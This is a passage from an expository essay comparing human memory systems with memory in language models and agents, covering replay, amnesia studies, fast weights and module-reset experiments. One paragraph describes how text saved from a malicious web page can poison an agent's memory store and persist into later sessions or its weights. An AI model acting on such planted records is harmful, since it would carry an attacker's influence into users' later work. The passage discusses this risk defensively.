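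Recordings from rats support the idea of replay. Hippocampal cells that fired together while a rat explored an enclosure also fired together when it later slept elsewhere, but not when it slept before exploring. According to Kumaran and colleagues, replay runs about 20 times faster than the original experience, and rats consolidate less when experimenters disrupt the bursts of activity in which it occurs. Lesion experiments also support the idea. In two rat studies, animals that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning performed at chance, while animals that lost it later did much better. Waiting longer before the lesion should not have improved performance if the brain had kept both a short-lived copy and a long-lived copy from the start.

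### Changes to the theory since 1995

The cortex sometimes learns faster than the original theory implied. Kumaran and colleagues describe rats that took several weeks to learn where in an arena to find each of six flavours of food. The rats then learned the locations of two new flavours from one exposure each, and still remembered them after experimenters removed the hippocampus two days later. In a new arena, they did not learn this quickly. Similarly, in simulations, a network already trained on birds quickly learned about another bird that could fly, but needed slow, interleaved training to learn about one that swam instead. Kumaran and colleagues therefore revised the theory so that the speed of cortical learning depends on how well new information fits what the cortex already holds.

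The role of the hippocampus has also been revised. People who study the pairs A–B and B–C can often work out that A goes with C, and the hippocampus seems to help. In one model, it does this by recirculating its output, so that recalling one stored pair triggers recall of the next. The hippocampus can also replay some memories more than others. A child who has met many friendly dogs and then one frightening dog may replay the frightening encounter often enough that the ordinary ones don't outweigh it.

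Too much consolidation can worsen predictions about new cases. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023), in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, modelled the hippocampus as a notebook that memorises examples at once, and the cortex as a student that learns as the notebook replays them. When the examples followed a perfectly reliable rule, further replay kept improving the student's predictions for new cases. When they contained noise, replay helped at first and then made predictions worse, because the student learned the noise as well. In very unpredictable environments, any replay could do harm. Sun and colleagues propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this helps with new situations. By the same reasoning, an agent should not train its weights on everything in its store, and should keep details such as the time of last Tuesday's appointment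 only as records.

Neuroscientists also dispute how completely memories leave the hippocampus. *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective* cites studies in which hippocampal damage impaired both old and new episodic memories, and brain scans that showed hippocampal activity when people recalled vivid events from any period of life. *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* contrasts the standard account with two others in which the hippocampus stays involved. Memories may also lose detail without leaving the hippocampus. In *Neurogenesis-dependent transformation of hippocampal memory traces during systems consolidation*, Golbabaei, Coelho and colleagues (2025) found evidence in mice that reorganisation inside the hippocampus caused this loss. A comparison with machines should therefore require some route from fast to slow storage, but not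 the complete transfer of every memory.

### The match with agents and its missing link

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to AI in *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*. Like Jia and colleagues, they compare the core model's weights with the cortex, but they compare the hippocampus with a long-term store combined with in-context learning. Neither part would be enough alone, since the context is too short-lived and a stored record has no effect until the software retrieves it.

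The match is good in several respects. Adding a record takes one operation and leaves the other records intact, so the store itself has no catastrophic forgetting. The weights hold structure learned from a vast number of examples. There is also a parallel to the linking of separate episodes, in a question-answering program that Kumaran and colleagues describe. Asked where the milk is, the program first finds "Joe left the milk", then uses it to find "Joe travelled to the office", and answers "the office".

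However, the theory divides memory differently from Squire. Its slow system covers semantic knowledge and perception as well as skilled action, and Kumaran and colleagues place episodic, semantic and implicit memory tasks on a continuum, with both systems contributing to varying degrees. So even if weights matched the cortex perfectly, that would not show whether they are semantic or procedural memory.

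Model weights also acquire knowledge differently from the brain. In the brain, the hippocampus turns a single stream of experience into interleaved training. A language model's developer has the whole training set and can mix the examples in advance, so training requires nothing like a hippocampus. The need arises after release, when the agent encounters tasks one at a time.

The ordinary agent lacks the link on which the theory depends, because it writes and retrieves records but never trains its weights on them. Dorovatas and colleagues observe that current memory systems adapt almost entirely through external memory while the core model stays frozen. Xu and colleagues make the same point about "sleep-time compute", a proposal by the developers of MemGPT, an agent with a managed store, to process memories while the agent is idle. The procedure rewrites the notes but does not change the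 weights.

This difference leads to opposite predictions about memory loss. In the standard theory, an old human memory can survive the loss of the hippocampus because the cortex has had years to learn it. An agent's year-old record depends on the store as much as yesterday's does, and deleting either removes its lesson completely. The store is therefore a poor analogue of consolidation, though complete deletion is convenient for a user who wants something forgotten.

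Machines can have such a link. Kumaran and colleagues describe the Deep Q-Network, a program that reached human-level performance on many Atari video games. It stored its experiences and trained its weights on replayed samples of them. This replay, partly inspired by the theory, was critical to its success. Dorovatas and colleagues propose something similar for language-model agents. In occasional offline periods, the agent would replay its stored memories, distil what is useful into the core model, and compress or forget some of the records. They regard the design as an open research problem because methods that keep updating the core model are still prone to catastrophic forgetting. Putting the updates in a separate neural memory only moves the forgetting to that component.

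Even with such a link, some records belong outside the weights. Because written records are easy to inspect and delete, Xu and colleagues recommend leaving raw, personal and short-lived information in the store, and putting lasting lessons into adapters that an engineer can switch off. However, if an agent saves text from a malicious web page, that one attack can affect its later sessions. In their simplified model, each interaction has probability p of leaving a harmful record that the agent can later retrieve, so the chance of at least one after N interactions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in 1,000, the chance after 1,000 interactions is about 63%, assuming nobody detects or deletes anything. Consolidation could then carry the harmful record into the weights, where it would be harder to find and remove.

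### A theorem about unseen combinations

Xu and colleagues argue that an agent without consolidation can also generalise less well. They point to research in which physics novices sorted problems by surface features, such as the presence of an inclined plane, while experts sorted them by principles, such as the conservation of energy. They suggest that an agent that only adds to its store is like a novice with better notes. The analogy may not fully hold, because a language model already has a great deal of expertise from training, and retrieved notes can contain principles as well as examples. Their theorem makes the claim about generalisation more precise.

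Suppose a field has k basic concepts, and the agent must learn what happens when any two of them combine, for example how two drugs interact. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 possible pairs, and the agent has stored the answers for n of them. The theorem assumes, in the agent's favor, that retrieval always finds a stored pair and that the model then answers correctly. For an unseen pair, the model can reason from retrieved examples, but its accuracy is assumed to be at most ā. A tester can check this assumption, called bounded in-context accuracy, by measuring performance on pairs held back from the store.

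Average accuracy over all pairs is then at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) × ā

If the target accuracy is T, rearranging gives the smallest number of stored pairs that could reach it:

n ≥ N × (T − ā)/(1 − ā)

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If the target is 90% and the model gets 60% of unseen pairs right, the agent must store at least (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 75% of all pairs, which is 3,713 rounded up. The stored pairs plus 60% of the remaining 1,237 give about 4,455 correct answers, or 90% of 4,950. With 200 concepts the requirement rises to 14,925, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts.

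The result depends heavily on ā, as the table shows for 100 concepts and a 90% target.

| In-context accuracy on unseen pairs | Minimum number of stored pairs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4,455 |
| 30% | 4,243 |
| 60% | 3,713 |
| 80% | 2,475 |
| 89% | 450 |
| 90% or more | 0 |

At 90% the bound vanishes, since the model already meets the target on pairs it has never seen, and the theorem gives no advantage to learning in weights. Xu and colleagues accept this and add that better retrieval, more examples or a rule worked out in context can all raise ā. They also note that, according to work on latent learning, ideal retrieval can unlock abilities already present in a model's weights.

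The other half of the theorem concerns a learner that changes its weights. If the answers follow a rule from a known family of complexity d, the number of examples it needs is at most proportional to

(d log(1/δ) + log(1/β))/δ

where δ is the error rate it may have and β is the chance that learning fails. The number of concepts does not appear, so for a simple rule this learner needs far fewer examples than the store. Xu and colleagues construct a case from arithmetic. The concepts are numbers, and the answer for a and b is the remainder when ab + c is divided by a prime p, with c unknown. If p is 101 and the answer for 7 and 9 is 70, then c must be 7, and the learner can compute every other pair.

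The same case exposes a weakness in the comparison, because a frozen model that retrieves this one example and does the subtraction also discovers c, and can then answer every pair. Xu and colleagues exclude this by assuming that frozen models do badly at such arithmetic when p is large, but that depends on the model and may change. The theorem also doesn't establish that fine-tuning a language model finds the rule so efficiently, since its guarantee covers only "an appropriate learner" that searches a family of rules containing the right one.

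Xu and colleagues report no test on a frontier model with matched computing budgets, and in the published comparisons they review, different methods do better on different tasks. They say their argument would be refuted in a given field if a frozen system consistently matched an updateable one on new combinations, given the same experience and resources. Their point about persistence would still hold, because the frozen agent loses what it has learned when a tester withholds the record.

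### Attention as temporary weights

The argument so far has treated the context as fast and the weights as slow, but another line of theory describes the context itself as a set of weights that change quickly. *Double-Take* (Raghavan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) describes fast weights as parameters that a model rewrites temporarily while it processes a sequence. It notes that linear attention, a simplified form of the attention in ordinary transformers, can be interpreted as this kind of memory.

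The interpretation follows from a short calculation. For a query q, linear attention multiplies each earlier value vᵢ by the match between its key kᵢ and the query, and adds up the results:

Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = Mq

The matrix M contains everything the layer has kept from the context, and it acts on the query just as a trained weight matrix would. The memories stored in it can also interfere with each other. If two keys have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6, a query equal to the first key returns v₁ + 0.6v₂, which mixes part of the second memory into the first.

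A single training step would also produce M. The objective −Σ vᵢ · (Mkᵢ) falls as the outputs Mkᵢ agree better with their values vᵢ. If M starts at zero, one training step of size 1 on this objective adds exactly Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. This is the intuition behind the claim that in-context learning is an implicit weight update. Xu and colleagues cite Akyürek and colleagues and Dai and colleagues as showing that, when self-attention is linear, in-context learning implements gradient descent, the procedure used in training.

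The exact equivalence doesn't extend to standard transformers. Their attention passes the match scores through a nonlinear function called softmax, so the sum can't be collapsed into one fixed-size matrix. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (Zhao and Jones, 2026) explains that softmax attention keeps a separate key and value for every past token. Some recent designs alternate softmax layers with layers related to linear attention, so the theory describes part of what they do, but "implicit weight update" is an analogy when applied to a large model as a whole.

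Even where the equivalence is exact, the trained weights θ stay the same, and M disappears with the context. Xu and colleagues rely on this in their reply. But the analogy weakens one objection to comparing the context with the hippocampus, which is that the context holds text while the hippocampus holds connection strengths. The hippocampus stores memories in rapidly changing connections, and M is a reasonable mathematical counterpart of these connections.

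### Memory layers that change during use

Some models include fast weights. Zhao and Jones added memory layers with 262,144 slots each to small language models of about 112 million parameters. To find the right slots, a layer splits its query in half and compares each half with 512 partial keys, which takes 1,024 comparisons instead of 262,144. It then reads the eight best-matching slots. After each block of text, the software compares what the layer returned with what it should have returned and corrects the slots by gradient descent. The slots keep changing this way during ordinary use, while the rest of the weights stay fixed. Zhao and Jones call the fixed weights semantic memory and the changing ones episodic memory.

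They tested the layers by hiding five codes, each paired with a six-digit number, in a long text and then asking for one of the numbers. In many of the models without full attention, accuracy was below 10% after one reading, above 50% after two, and above 70% with further readings. The memory updated only once per reading, so the models needed several writes to store an arbitrary pair reliably. The label "episodic" fits this poorly, since people can remember an event after experiencing it once. After training, models that also had full attention barely used the new layers. In a separate test, the layers adapted to new kinds of text but had trouble retaining what they had learned, so a fast memory made of weights can have the same problem that the hippocampus is supposed to solve.

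Raghavan and colleagues traced failures in a similar memory to two causes. The first was interference among many associations written in a single step. Writing them in several partial updates largely removed the interference, and a small memory with 32 dimensions then recalled 93% of 32 associations. The second was that a key and its value could be at different positions in the sequence. Extra capacity did not help with this, and recall stayed at the chance level of 10% until the model mixed neighbouring positions before writing, which raised it to 92%. In complementary learning systems theory, the hippocampus specializes in tying together the separate elements of an event. These experiments suggest that a memory does not automatically gain this ability by being fast and large.

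### Networks that turn context into adapters

Another method uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs weights for another network, to move a lesson from text into weights without ordinary training. Earlier hypernetworks could turn a task description or a document into a LoRA adapter. *vSFT* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one to let an agent learn from its mistakes. When the agent fails a task, a supervising model writes an explanation of what went wrong and a reusable piece of advice. The hypernetwork takes this text, along with the agent's instructions and examples, and produces an adapter. The agent then tries again with the adapter attached and without the advice in its context.

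Wen and colleagues first collected successful attempts by an agent that had such advice in its context. They then trained the hypernetwork to produce adapters that led the agent to take the same actions without seeing the advice. With a small agent model, the method beat Reflexion, which puts the feedback in the context, by 13.9% in success rate on simulated household tasks and by 18.2% on a simulated shopping site. Wen and colleagues observe that agents often fail to follow even good advice in their context.

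This is an exception to the usual association between weights and slow, lasting change. The agent's effective weights change after one failure, and the change can be brief because each new adapter replaces the last. A short queue of written feedback persists between attempts, and the hypernetwork builds the next adapter from it. Slow learning is still necessary, since the hypernetwork needed extensive training before it could generate a useful adapter in one pass. Similarly, the rats that learned new flavours after a single exposure had already spent weeks learning the arena.

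Wen and colleagues also merged adapters from individual tasks into a persistent one, which improved performance on new tasks. An agent that does this can turn written experience into lasting weights. Unlike hippocampal replay, the hypernetwork converts a written lesson directly, without interleaving it with older experience.

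## Damage studies: amnesia in people, module resets in networks

Much of the evidence that people have more than one memory system comes from patients with brain damage. If an injury takes away someone's memory for events but leaves their ability to learn a skill, the two abilities probably depend on different parts of the brain. Neural networks allow more precise experiments, because a researcher can reset one component and leave the rest unchanged. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used such methods to test whether transformers learn facts and procedures in different components.

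### What H.M. lost and kept

H.M. was Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed much of the medial temporal lobe from both sides of his brain, including large parts of the hippocampus. The operation reduced his seizures, but he could no longer form lasting memories of events. His general intelligence and perception remained intact. According to Squire and Wixted, he also recognised people who became famous before his operation at least as well as others his age did.

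His working memory survived too. In one test, H.M. and a group of healthy volunteers repeated strings of digits that grew by one digit after each success, with up to 25 attempts at each length. The volunteers eventually managed 20 digits. H.M. repeated six digits on his first attempt but never managed seven. According to Squire and Wixted, six digits fitted in his working memory, and anything longer required long-term memory.

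In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that H.M., who had amnesia, could still learn a skill. She asked him to trace the outline of a star while he saw his hand and the paper only in a mirror. He went outside the lines about 30 times on his first attempt, about 20 on his second and five or six on his tenth. By the third day he made almost no errors, although he did not remember having done the task before. Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found in *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* that he kept the skill for a year. He was not unusual among people with amnesia. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 amnesic patients on rotor pursuit, in which a person tries to keep a stylus on a moving target, and all 28 learned it normally.

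A language model agent with fixed weights and no retrieval store retains less from experience than H.M. did. Like him, it has old knowledge and can use whatever is in front of it, but it keeps no memory of yesterday's conversation. H.M. still got better at mirror drawing from one day to the next, which such an agent could not do.

Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that H.M. retained a skill in the full sense. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, point out that he received verbal instructions each time, which supplied facts he could not retain, such as what to do to begin. In their view, he kept only "motor acuity", or greater precision in carrying out an action, while a skill also requires knowing which action to choose. Even for people, then, it can be misleading to assign a whole skill to one memory system. A fine-tuned model may similarly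 need an instruction in its context before it applies a procedure stored in its weights.

### Mirror reading and weather prediction

For some time after Milner's report, researchers regarded motor skills as a special case. Cohen and Squire's 1980 mirror-reading experiment extended the finding to a perceptual skill. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes the design. Six healthy volunteers and eight patients read aloud sets of three mirror-reversed nouns on three consecutive days and again 13 weeks later. Four of the patients had Korsakoff's syndrome (a memory disorder usually linked to alcoholism), three had amnesia after electroconvulsive therapy, and one had another brain injury.

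Half the sets of words recurred during the experiment, and the rest appeared only once. Improvement on new words reflected the skill of mirror reading, while improvement on repeated words could also reflect memory for the words themselves. Everyone became faster at both and improved more on the repeated words, but repetition helped the patients less than the other participants.

A single memory system could also explain these results. If remembering a conversation demands more of that system than learning to read mirrored words, moderate damage would impair memory for the conversation and spare the reading skill. Researchers can test this explanation by looking for patients with the reverse pattern. Finding both patterns, called a double dissociation, would rule out the possibility that one task is simply harder than the other.

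Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996) reported such a pair of findings in *A neostriatal habit learning system in humans*. Their weather prediction task used four cards, each with a different pattern of shapes. On each trial, the participant sees some of the cards, predicts rain or sunshine, and learns whether the prediction was right. Two of the cards each go with one outcome about 75% of the time, and the other two about 57% of the time. Because a card that went with rain on one trial may go with sunshine on the next, Knowlton and colleagues reasoned that remembering single trials would help little and that people would have to learn the odds gradually.

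Squire and Zola (1996), in *Structure and function of declarative and nondeclarative memory systems*, report that the amnesic patients learned normally at first, improving from 50% to about 65% correct in 50 trials, but did badly on factual questions about the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts the neostriatum (the main part of the striatum), failed to learn the task but remembered the training session.

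### Objections to the inference

A double dissociation is good evidence against the explanation that one system handles both tasks and one task is simply harder. It is weaker evidence that each task uses only one system, or that the systems work independently. *Asking the right questions* makes the assumptions explicit. If people with amnesia can do a task and people with diseases of the basal ganglia cannot, a researcher may infer that the procedural system can support the task alone. But a healthy person, with both systems available, might not do the task that way.

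Shohamy, Myers and colleagues (2008), in *Basal ganglia and dopamine contributions to probabilistic category learning*, note that amnesic patients matched healthy people on the weather task only for about the first 50 trials and then fell behind. The usual version has 14 combinations of cards, so healthy people may eventually remember some of them. Declarative memory would then help them with a task that researchers had chosen to test habit learning.

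People can also reach similar scores by different methods, so equal scores in amnesic and healthy groups do not establish that the groups learned the same thing. Researchers count an answer as correct if it is the best bet for the cards shown, whatever the weather on that trial. By this measure, someone who uses only one informative card can score 75%, about as well as most healthy people. A person could adopt this rule after one trial, with no gradual learning. Shohamy and colleagues compared the choices of healthy young adults with the choices that each strategy would produce. Simple rules fitted 90% of the participants better than the optimal strategy did, although participants shifted towards the optimal strategy later in training.

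In *Cortico-striatal contributions to category learning*, Price found evidence that success at the weather task depends on explicit processes such as testing hypotheses. Healthy older adults and patients with Parkinson's disease both did poorly on it. Only the patients did poorly on another task, which required people to integrate several kinds of information. These results weaken the case for using the weather task as a test of habit learning, but they support the broader idea that people have an implicit learning system.

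The match between brain structures and types of memory is also inexact. Shohamy and colleagues cite patients with basal ganglia damage who succeeded on nondeclarative tasks or failed on declarative ones, and brain scans that show activity in both the basal ganglia and the medial temporal lobe during either kind of task. Early accounts oversimplified even the most famous lesion, H.M.'s. A postmortem examination found that about half of his hippocampal tissue had survived and that he had a separate lesion in the prefrontal cortex.

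The tasks themselves are also hard to classify. *Learning to remember* (Mullally and Maguire, 2014) describes an "amnesia filter", which counts a task as declarative if adults with hippocampal amnesia do badly at it. This practice led to the complaint that nondeclarative tasks are defined circularly. An alternative "parameter filter" classifies tasks by whether performance changes with factors such as the delay before the test, as declarative memory typically does. The two filters do not always settle how a task should be classified. In one experiment, infants learn to kick to move a mobile tied to their ankle by a ribbon. Some researchers attribute this learning to a primitive nondeclarative system, but it is sensitive to delay and context, and the amnesia filter cannot be applied because adults with amnesia cannot take the test.

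### Learning facts without remembering events

Declarative memory covers both facts and events, and brain damage can affect one more than the other. H.M., however, had great difficulty both learning new facts and remembering events. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* describes an attempt to teach him eight rare words, including "quotidian" and "manumit". Healthy volunteers needed an average of 7.3 trials. H.M. had learned none of the words when the researchers stopped after 20 trials, and they estimated that he would have needed 335.

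Damage early in life can have a different result. In developmental amnesia, hippocampal damage in childhood, often from a lack of oxygen, leaves a person with severe difficulty remembering events. Yet they acquire much more general knowledge than this difficulty would suggest. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three such young people, who had attended mainstream schools and had low-average to average language skills and factual knowledge. *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* describes a later case, KA, a man with lifelong memory problems after severe oxygen deprivation as a newborn. He repeated himself without noticing and could not find his way in unfamiliar places. His IQ was 97, close to the population average of 100, but his score on a comparable memory scale was 53. His case is less direct evidence of how well facts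 can be learned, because an IQ score measures reasoning as well as acquired knowledge.

The extent of the damage may explain part of the difference from H.M. *A complementary systems account of word learning* notes that his lesion included cortex around the hippocampus, and that patients with damage confined to the hippocampus seem to have less trouble learning words. Age may matter too, since a child meets the same facts repeatedly over years of schooling.

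Facts can enter nondeclarative memory. E.P., a profoundly amnesic man, learned factual information very gradually through repetition, but he was not aware of having learned it and did not experience it as factual knowledge. The investigators suggested that the learning took place directly in his neocortex. To identify which human system holds a memory, researchers therefore have to examine how the person learned it and how they can use it, as well as its content.

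### Early searches for facts in transformers

Research on where transformers keep facts began with models whose training was already complete. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that the MLPs work as key-value memories. For an input x, with f as the MLP's nonlinear function and some details left out, the output is

MLP(x) = Σ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where each kᵢ is a row of the MLP's first weight matrix and each vᵢ is a column of its second. If x resembles the key kᵢ, the MLP adds more of the value vᵢ. On this interpretation, a pattern such as "the capital of Portugal" could match some keys, and their values could make "Lisbon" more likely.

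In 2022 Meng and colleagues looked for the layers that matter most for a given fact. They ran a model normally, ran it again with noise added to the subject of the sentence so that it lost the answer, and then restored the original internal vectors one at a time to see which brought the answer back. Middle-layer MLPs had a strong effect. Meng and colleagues then edited facts by changing the weights of such a layer. In its simplest form, an edit replaces a matrix W with

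W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

where k is the key for the subject and v* is the value that produces the new answer. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v*. A key at right angles to k is unaffected, though an overlapping key also changes its output. The method that Meng and colleagues used adds a correction to limit these side effects.

In 2023 Hase and colleagues found that the layer where tracing located a fact did not predict which MLP layer would be best to edit. A component can evidently have a large effect on recall without being the best place to change the memory. Similarly, damage to a brain region can disrupt recall without showing that the region stored the memory. These early studies also concerned facts and did not compare them with the learning of procedures.

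### Random sequences and graph searches

Peng and colleagues made that comparison with a transformer of 25 million weights, which they trained from scratch so that they knew everything it had learned. For declarative memory, they used 196,000 sequences of 64 tokens, each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Random sequences contain no rule for predicting the next token, so the model has to memorise them.

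They measured this memory in bits. Identifying one of 2,048 equally likely tokens takes log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits. The model predicts 63 tokens in each sequence, because the first has nothing before it, so a whole sequence requires 63 × 11 = 693 bits. The amount that the model has memorised about one sequence is

max{0, 693 + Σ log₂ p(xₜ | earlier tokens)}

where p is the probability that it gives to the correct token. A model that guesses at random gives each token a probability of 1/2,048, which contributes −11 bits, and the score is zero. If it is certain of every token and correct, the score is 693. If it gives every correct token a probability of one half, it loses one bit per token and scores 630. Peng and colleagues add up the scores for all the sequences.

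For procedural memory, the model had to search graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Each prompt described a new graph of 32 points and named a start and a target, and the model wrote out the lines followed by either a breadth-first or a depth-first search. Breadth-first search explores everything one step from the start, then everything two steps away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before going back to try another. The researchers tested the model on 10,000 graphs not in its training data and counted an answer as correct only if the entire search was right.

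In the first stage, Peng and colleagues trained all the weights on the sequences and on breadth-first search together. The model reached 93.25% on the search and stored 3.6 bits per weight, or about 90 million bits, roughly two-thirds of the information in the sequences. They had deliberately used more sequences than the model could memorise.

### Training one module at a time

In the second stage, the model learned either depth-first search or a new set of random sequences, while the researchers allowed only one type of module to change. The three types were attention's query and key weights (QK), which determine where the model reads from; attention's value and output weights (VO), which determine what it takes from there; and the MLPs. The MLPs contain 15.7 million weights, while QK and VO contain 4.2 million each, so the researchers also trained a random part of the MLPs with about 4.2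 million weights.

| Module in training | Depth-first search accuracy | New sequences, bits per trainable weight | Old sequences kept after learning depth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK | About 91.2% | 1.54 | 54% |
| VO | About 91.2% | 2.30 | 19% |
| All MLP weights | 90.5% | 2.80 | 28% |
| Part of the MLPs | About 86% | 2.70 | 39% |

The two attention modules learned the new search best, and the MLPs memorised new sequences best. Peng and colleagues call this a double dissociation in plasticity (the ability to learn). The dissociation is a matter of degree, since every module could learn some of both tasks. With all their weights available, the MLPs were less than one percentage point behind attention on the search, though the gap was clearer when the modules had equal numbers of weights.

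The last column could not be predicted from the other two. QK and VO learned depth-first search equally well, but the model kept 54% of the memorised sequences after QK was trained and only 19% after VO was trained. Training VO also caused more forgetting than training the MLPs, even though the MLPs were better at storing sequences. The results were similar when Peng and colleagues started with only enough sequences to fill half the model's estimated capacity, so an overfull memory does not explain them.

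The reverse test measured how well models retained breadth-first search after learning new sequences. None could still complete a whole search correctly. When the researchers gave the models the correct earlier steps and scored only the next token, accuracy was 59.5% after training part of the MLPs, 49.0% after training all of them, 22.8% after training QK and almost zero after training VO. At 60% per token, the chance of getting ten tokens in a row right is about 0.6% if the errors are independent, so models that retained part of the procedure could still fail every whole search.

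### Resetting a module and retraining

Deleting one module would be the closest equivalent of a brain lesion. Peng and colleagues report that removing any one module destroys both abilities, which leaves no dissociation to observe. They therefore reset one module's weights to random values, retrained the whole model and measured what came back.

For breadth-first search, they retrained the model on the same task after each reset and compared how quickly it recovered. Recovery was fastest after resetting the MLPs, followed by VO, then QK, and slowest after resetting all the attention weights. Resetting a small part of the MLPs hardly affected the search. This suggests that most of the procedure was in attention and survived the MLP resets.

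For the sequences, the researchers retrained a model on 10% of what it had memorised and tested it on the other 90%. A model cannot work out random tokens it was not retrained on, so anything it recalled from the 90% must have survived in the modules they had not reset. Neurologists have used similar reasoning about amnesia. Squire and Wixted describe patients with temporary amnesia who recover their ability to form memories but never remember what happened during the episode. Those memories were evidently not stored in a usable form, because if the patients had only been unable to access them, they should have regained them when the episode ended.

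With a light load of sequences, the model recovered 42% of the untrained material after a QK reset, 35% after a VO reset and none after an MLP reset. Peng and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly stored the sequences, while attention gave access to them. With the heaviest load, the model recovered 0.26% after an MLP reset, which suggests that attention begins to store sequences when the MLPs are full. However, the MLPs are much larger than the other modules, and the researchers do not report a reset of equal size for this part of the experiment, so some of the difference in recovery may come from how much of the model they randomised.

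Another experiment makes the distinction between storage and access more convincing. The researchers trained the model on depth-first search again, but mixed 1% of the old sequences into the training. VO training now preserved 76% of the old memory instead of 19%, close to the 80% for QK, and MLP training preserved 56%. Such a small sample could not have retaught the model most of the sequences, so much of what VO training had seemed to erase must still have been in the weights.

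### The same experiment on Qwen

Peng and colleagues then used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion weights that Alibaba released in 2024. They trained it on three procedures: predicting the output of a short program, turning a conversation into an instruction for another piece of software, and answering from a passage even if the passage contradicted what the model had learned. They also taught it almost 15,000 facts as questions and answers. The last column of the table gives the share of previously known facts that the model could still recall after learning to predict program output.

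| Module in training | Program output | Software instructions | Following the passage | Recall of new facts | Old facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 29.4% | 55.6% | 91.7% | 1.0% | 67.2% |
| VO | 29.2% | 53.5% | 94.5% | 30.0% | 33.0% |
| MLP | 21.1% | 41.3% | 80.7% | 92.2% | 6.8% |

The pattern of learning was the same as in the small model, but the differences between modules were much larger. When only the MLPs could change, the model recalled 92.2% of the new facts, almost as many as when all the modules could change (93.7%). When only QK could change, it recalled 1.0%. The MLPs in this model are far larger than the attention modules, and the researchers do not report an equal-sized comparison. But QK and VO are the same size, so size cannot explain why the model recalled 30 times as many facts with changes to VO as with changes to QK.

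QK again preserved the most old facts, but this time VO preserved more than the MLPs. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic procedures also draw on facts, so practising them works like the 1% reminder and maintains VO's access to the MLPs. This explanation fits their earlier result, but they did not test it directly in Qwen.

A developer adapting an agent might train only QK to teach it the procedure for travel-expense forms without losing the facts it already knows. But this would almost completely fail to teach it a new fact, such as that a particular user has moved to Lisbon.

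### A boundary inside the weights

In both models, the weights held both facts and procedures, so neither CoALA's label for the weights, procedural memory, nor Xu and colleagues' label, semantic memory, covers everything in them. If transformers have anything like the human division, part of it lies within the weights, between modules that work together on almost every output, rather than between the weights and the context window. The graph searches also needed both the method stored in the weights and the graph supplied in the context.

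The evidence for this division is limited. The larger of the two models has only half a billion weights and was chosen because it was weak enough to have room for improvement, so the pattern may not hold in today's largest models. Each type of module also appears in many layers, and its function may differ between layers. Realistic tasks are also mixed, since solving a mathematics problem, for example, requires both remembering theorems and knowing how to apply them.

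Calling the random sequences declarative memory is also questionable. Peng and colleagues classify them by content, as arbitrary information that the model has to store. They chose the labels before resetting anything, which avoids the circularity of the amnesia filter. But by Squire's behavioural criteria, memorising a sequence through repeated training and continuing it from its opening tokens could equally resemble a rigid habit. E.P. learned factual material in a similarly slow way, and investigators classed the result as nondeclarative. The questions and answers in the Qwen experiment are closer to ordinary facts, but the researchers tested whether the model could recall the answers to trained questions, not whether it could use them in new ways.

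A double dissociation between the weights and the context window would be even harder to obtain. Clearing the context can remove a fact and leave a trained skill intact, but it would remove the skill and leave the fact if the developer had trained the fact into the weights and supplied the skill in the context. Damaging the weights cannot provide the other half of the dissociation either, because a transformer with randomised weights cannot use anything in its context. Patients with Parkinson's disease, by contrast, could remember the weather session even though they could not learn the task.

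## Flexible use and verbal report: two tests of declarative memory

Researchers can compare weights with context, without damaging either, by testing what a model can do with information from each. Human memory research suggests two tests, since people can use a declarative memory in ways they have not practised and can usually state it. *Unconscious knowledge* (Augusto, 2011) surveys research on knowledge that typically has neither property. Native speakers, for instance, are good at spotting grammatical mistakes, but most cannot state the rules they follow.

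### The reversal curse

A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that language models often cannot do this with facts from their training. A model trained on "A is B" does not automatically learn "B is A".

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on invented facts about fictitious celebrities. One group of sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another put the description first. They rephrased every fact 30 times, which gave each group 900 documents. A third group stated facts in both orders, as a hint that such facts are reversible.

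| Order in training | Correct when the question keeps that order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question gave a description and asked for the name, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Changing the model size or using a much larger dataset did not help. But models could easily reverse a fact when the sentence stating it was in their context.

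This may result from how models learn. Training on a sentence that puts the name first raises P(description | name). The reversed question depends on P(name | description), which that sentence does not train. The two probabilities are logically connected, but training does not use that connection.

Swapping A and B in "A is B" does not always give a valid reversal, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. "A dog is a mammal" does not imply that a mammal is a dog, so a fair test has to use the correct inverse relation, such as "mammals include dogs".

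### The same facts in context and in weights

The 2023 experiments mainly concerned fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) systematically compared fine-tuning with in-context learning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of documents or put the documents in its context, and asked it the same questions in both cases.

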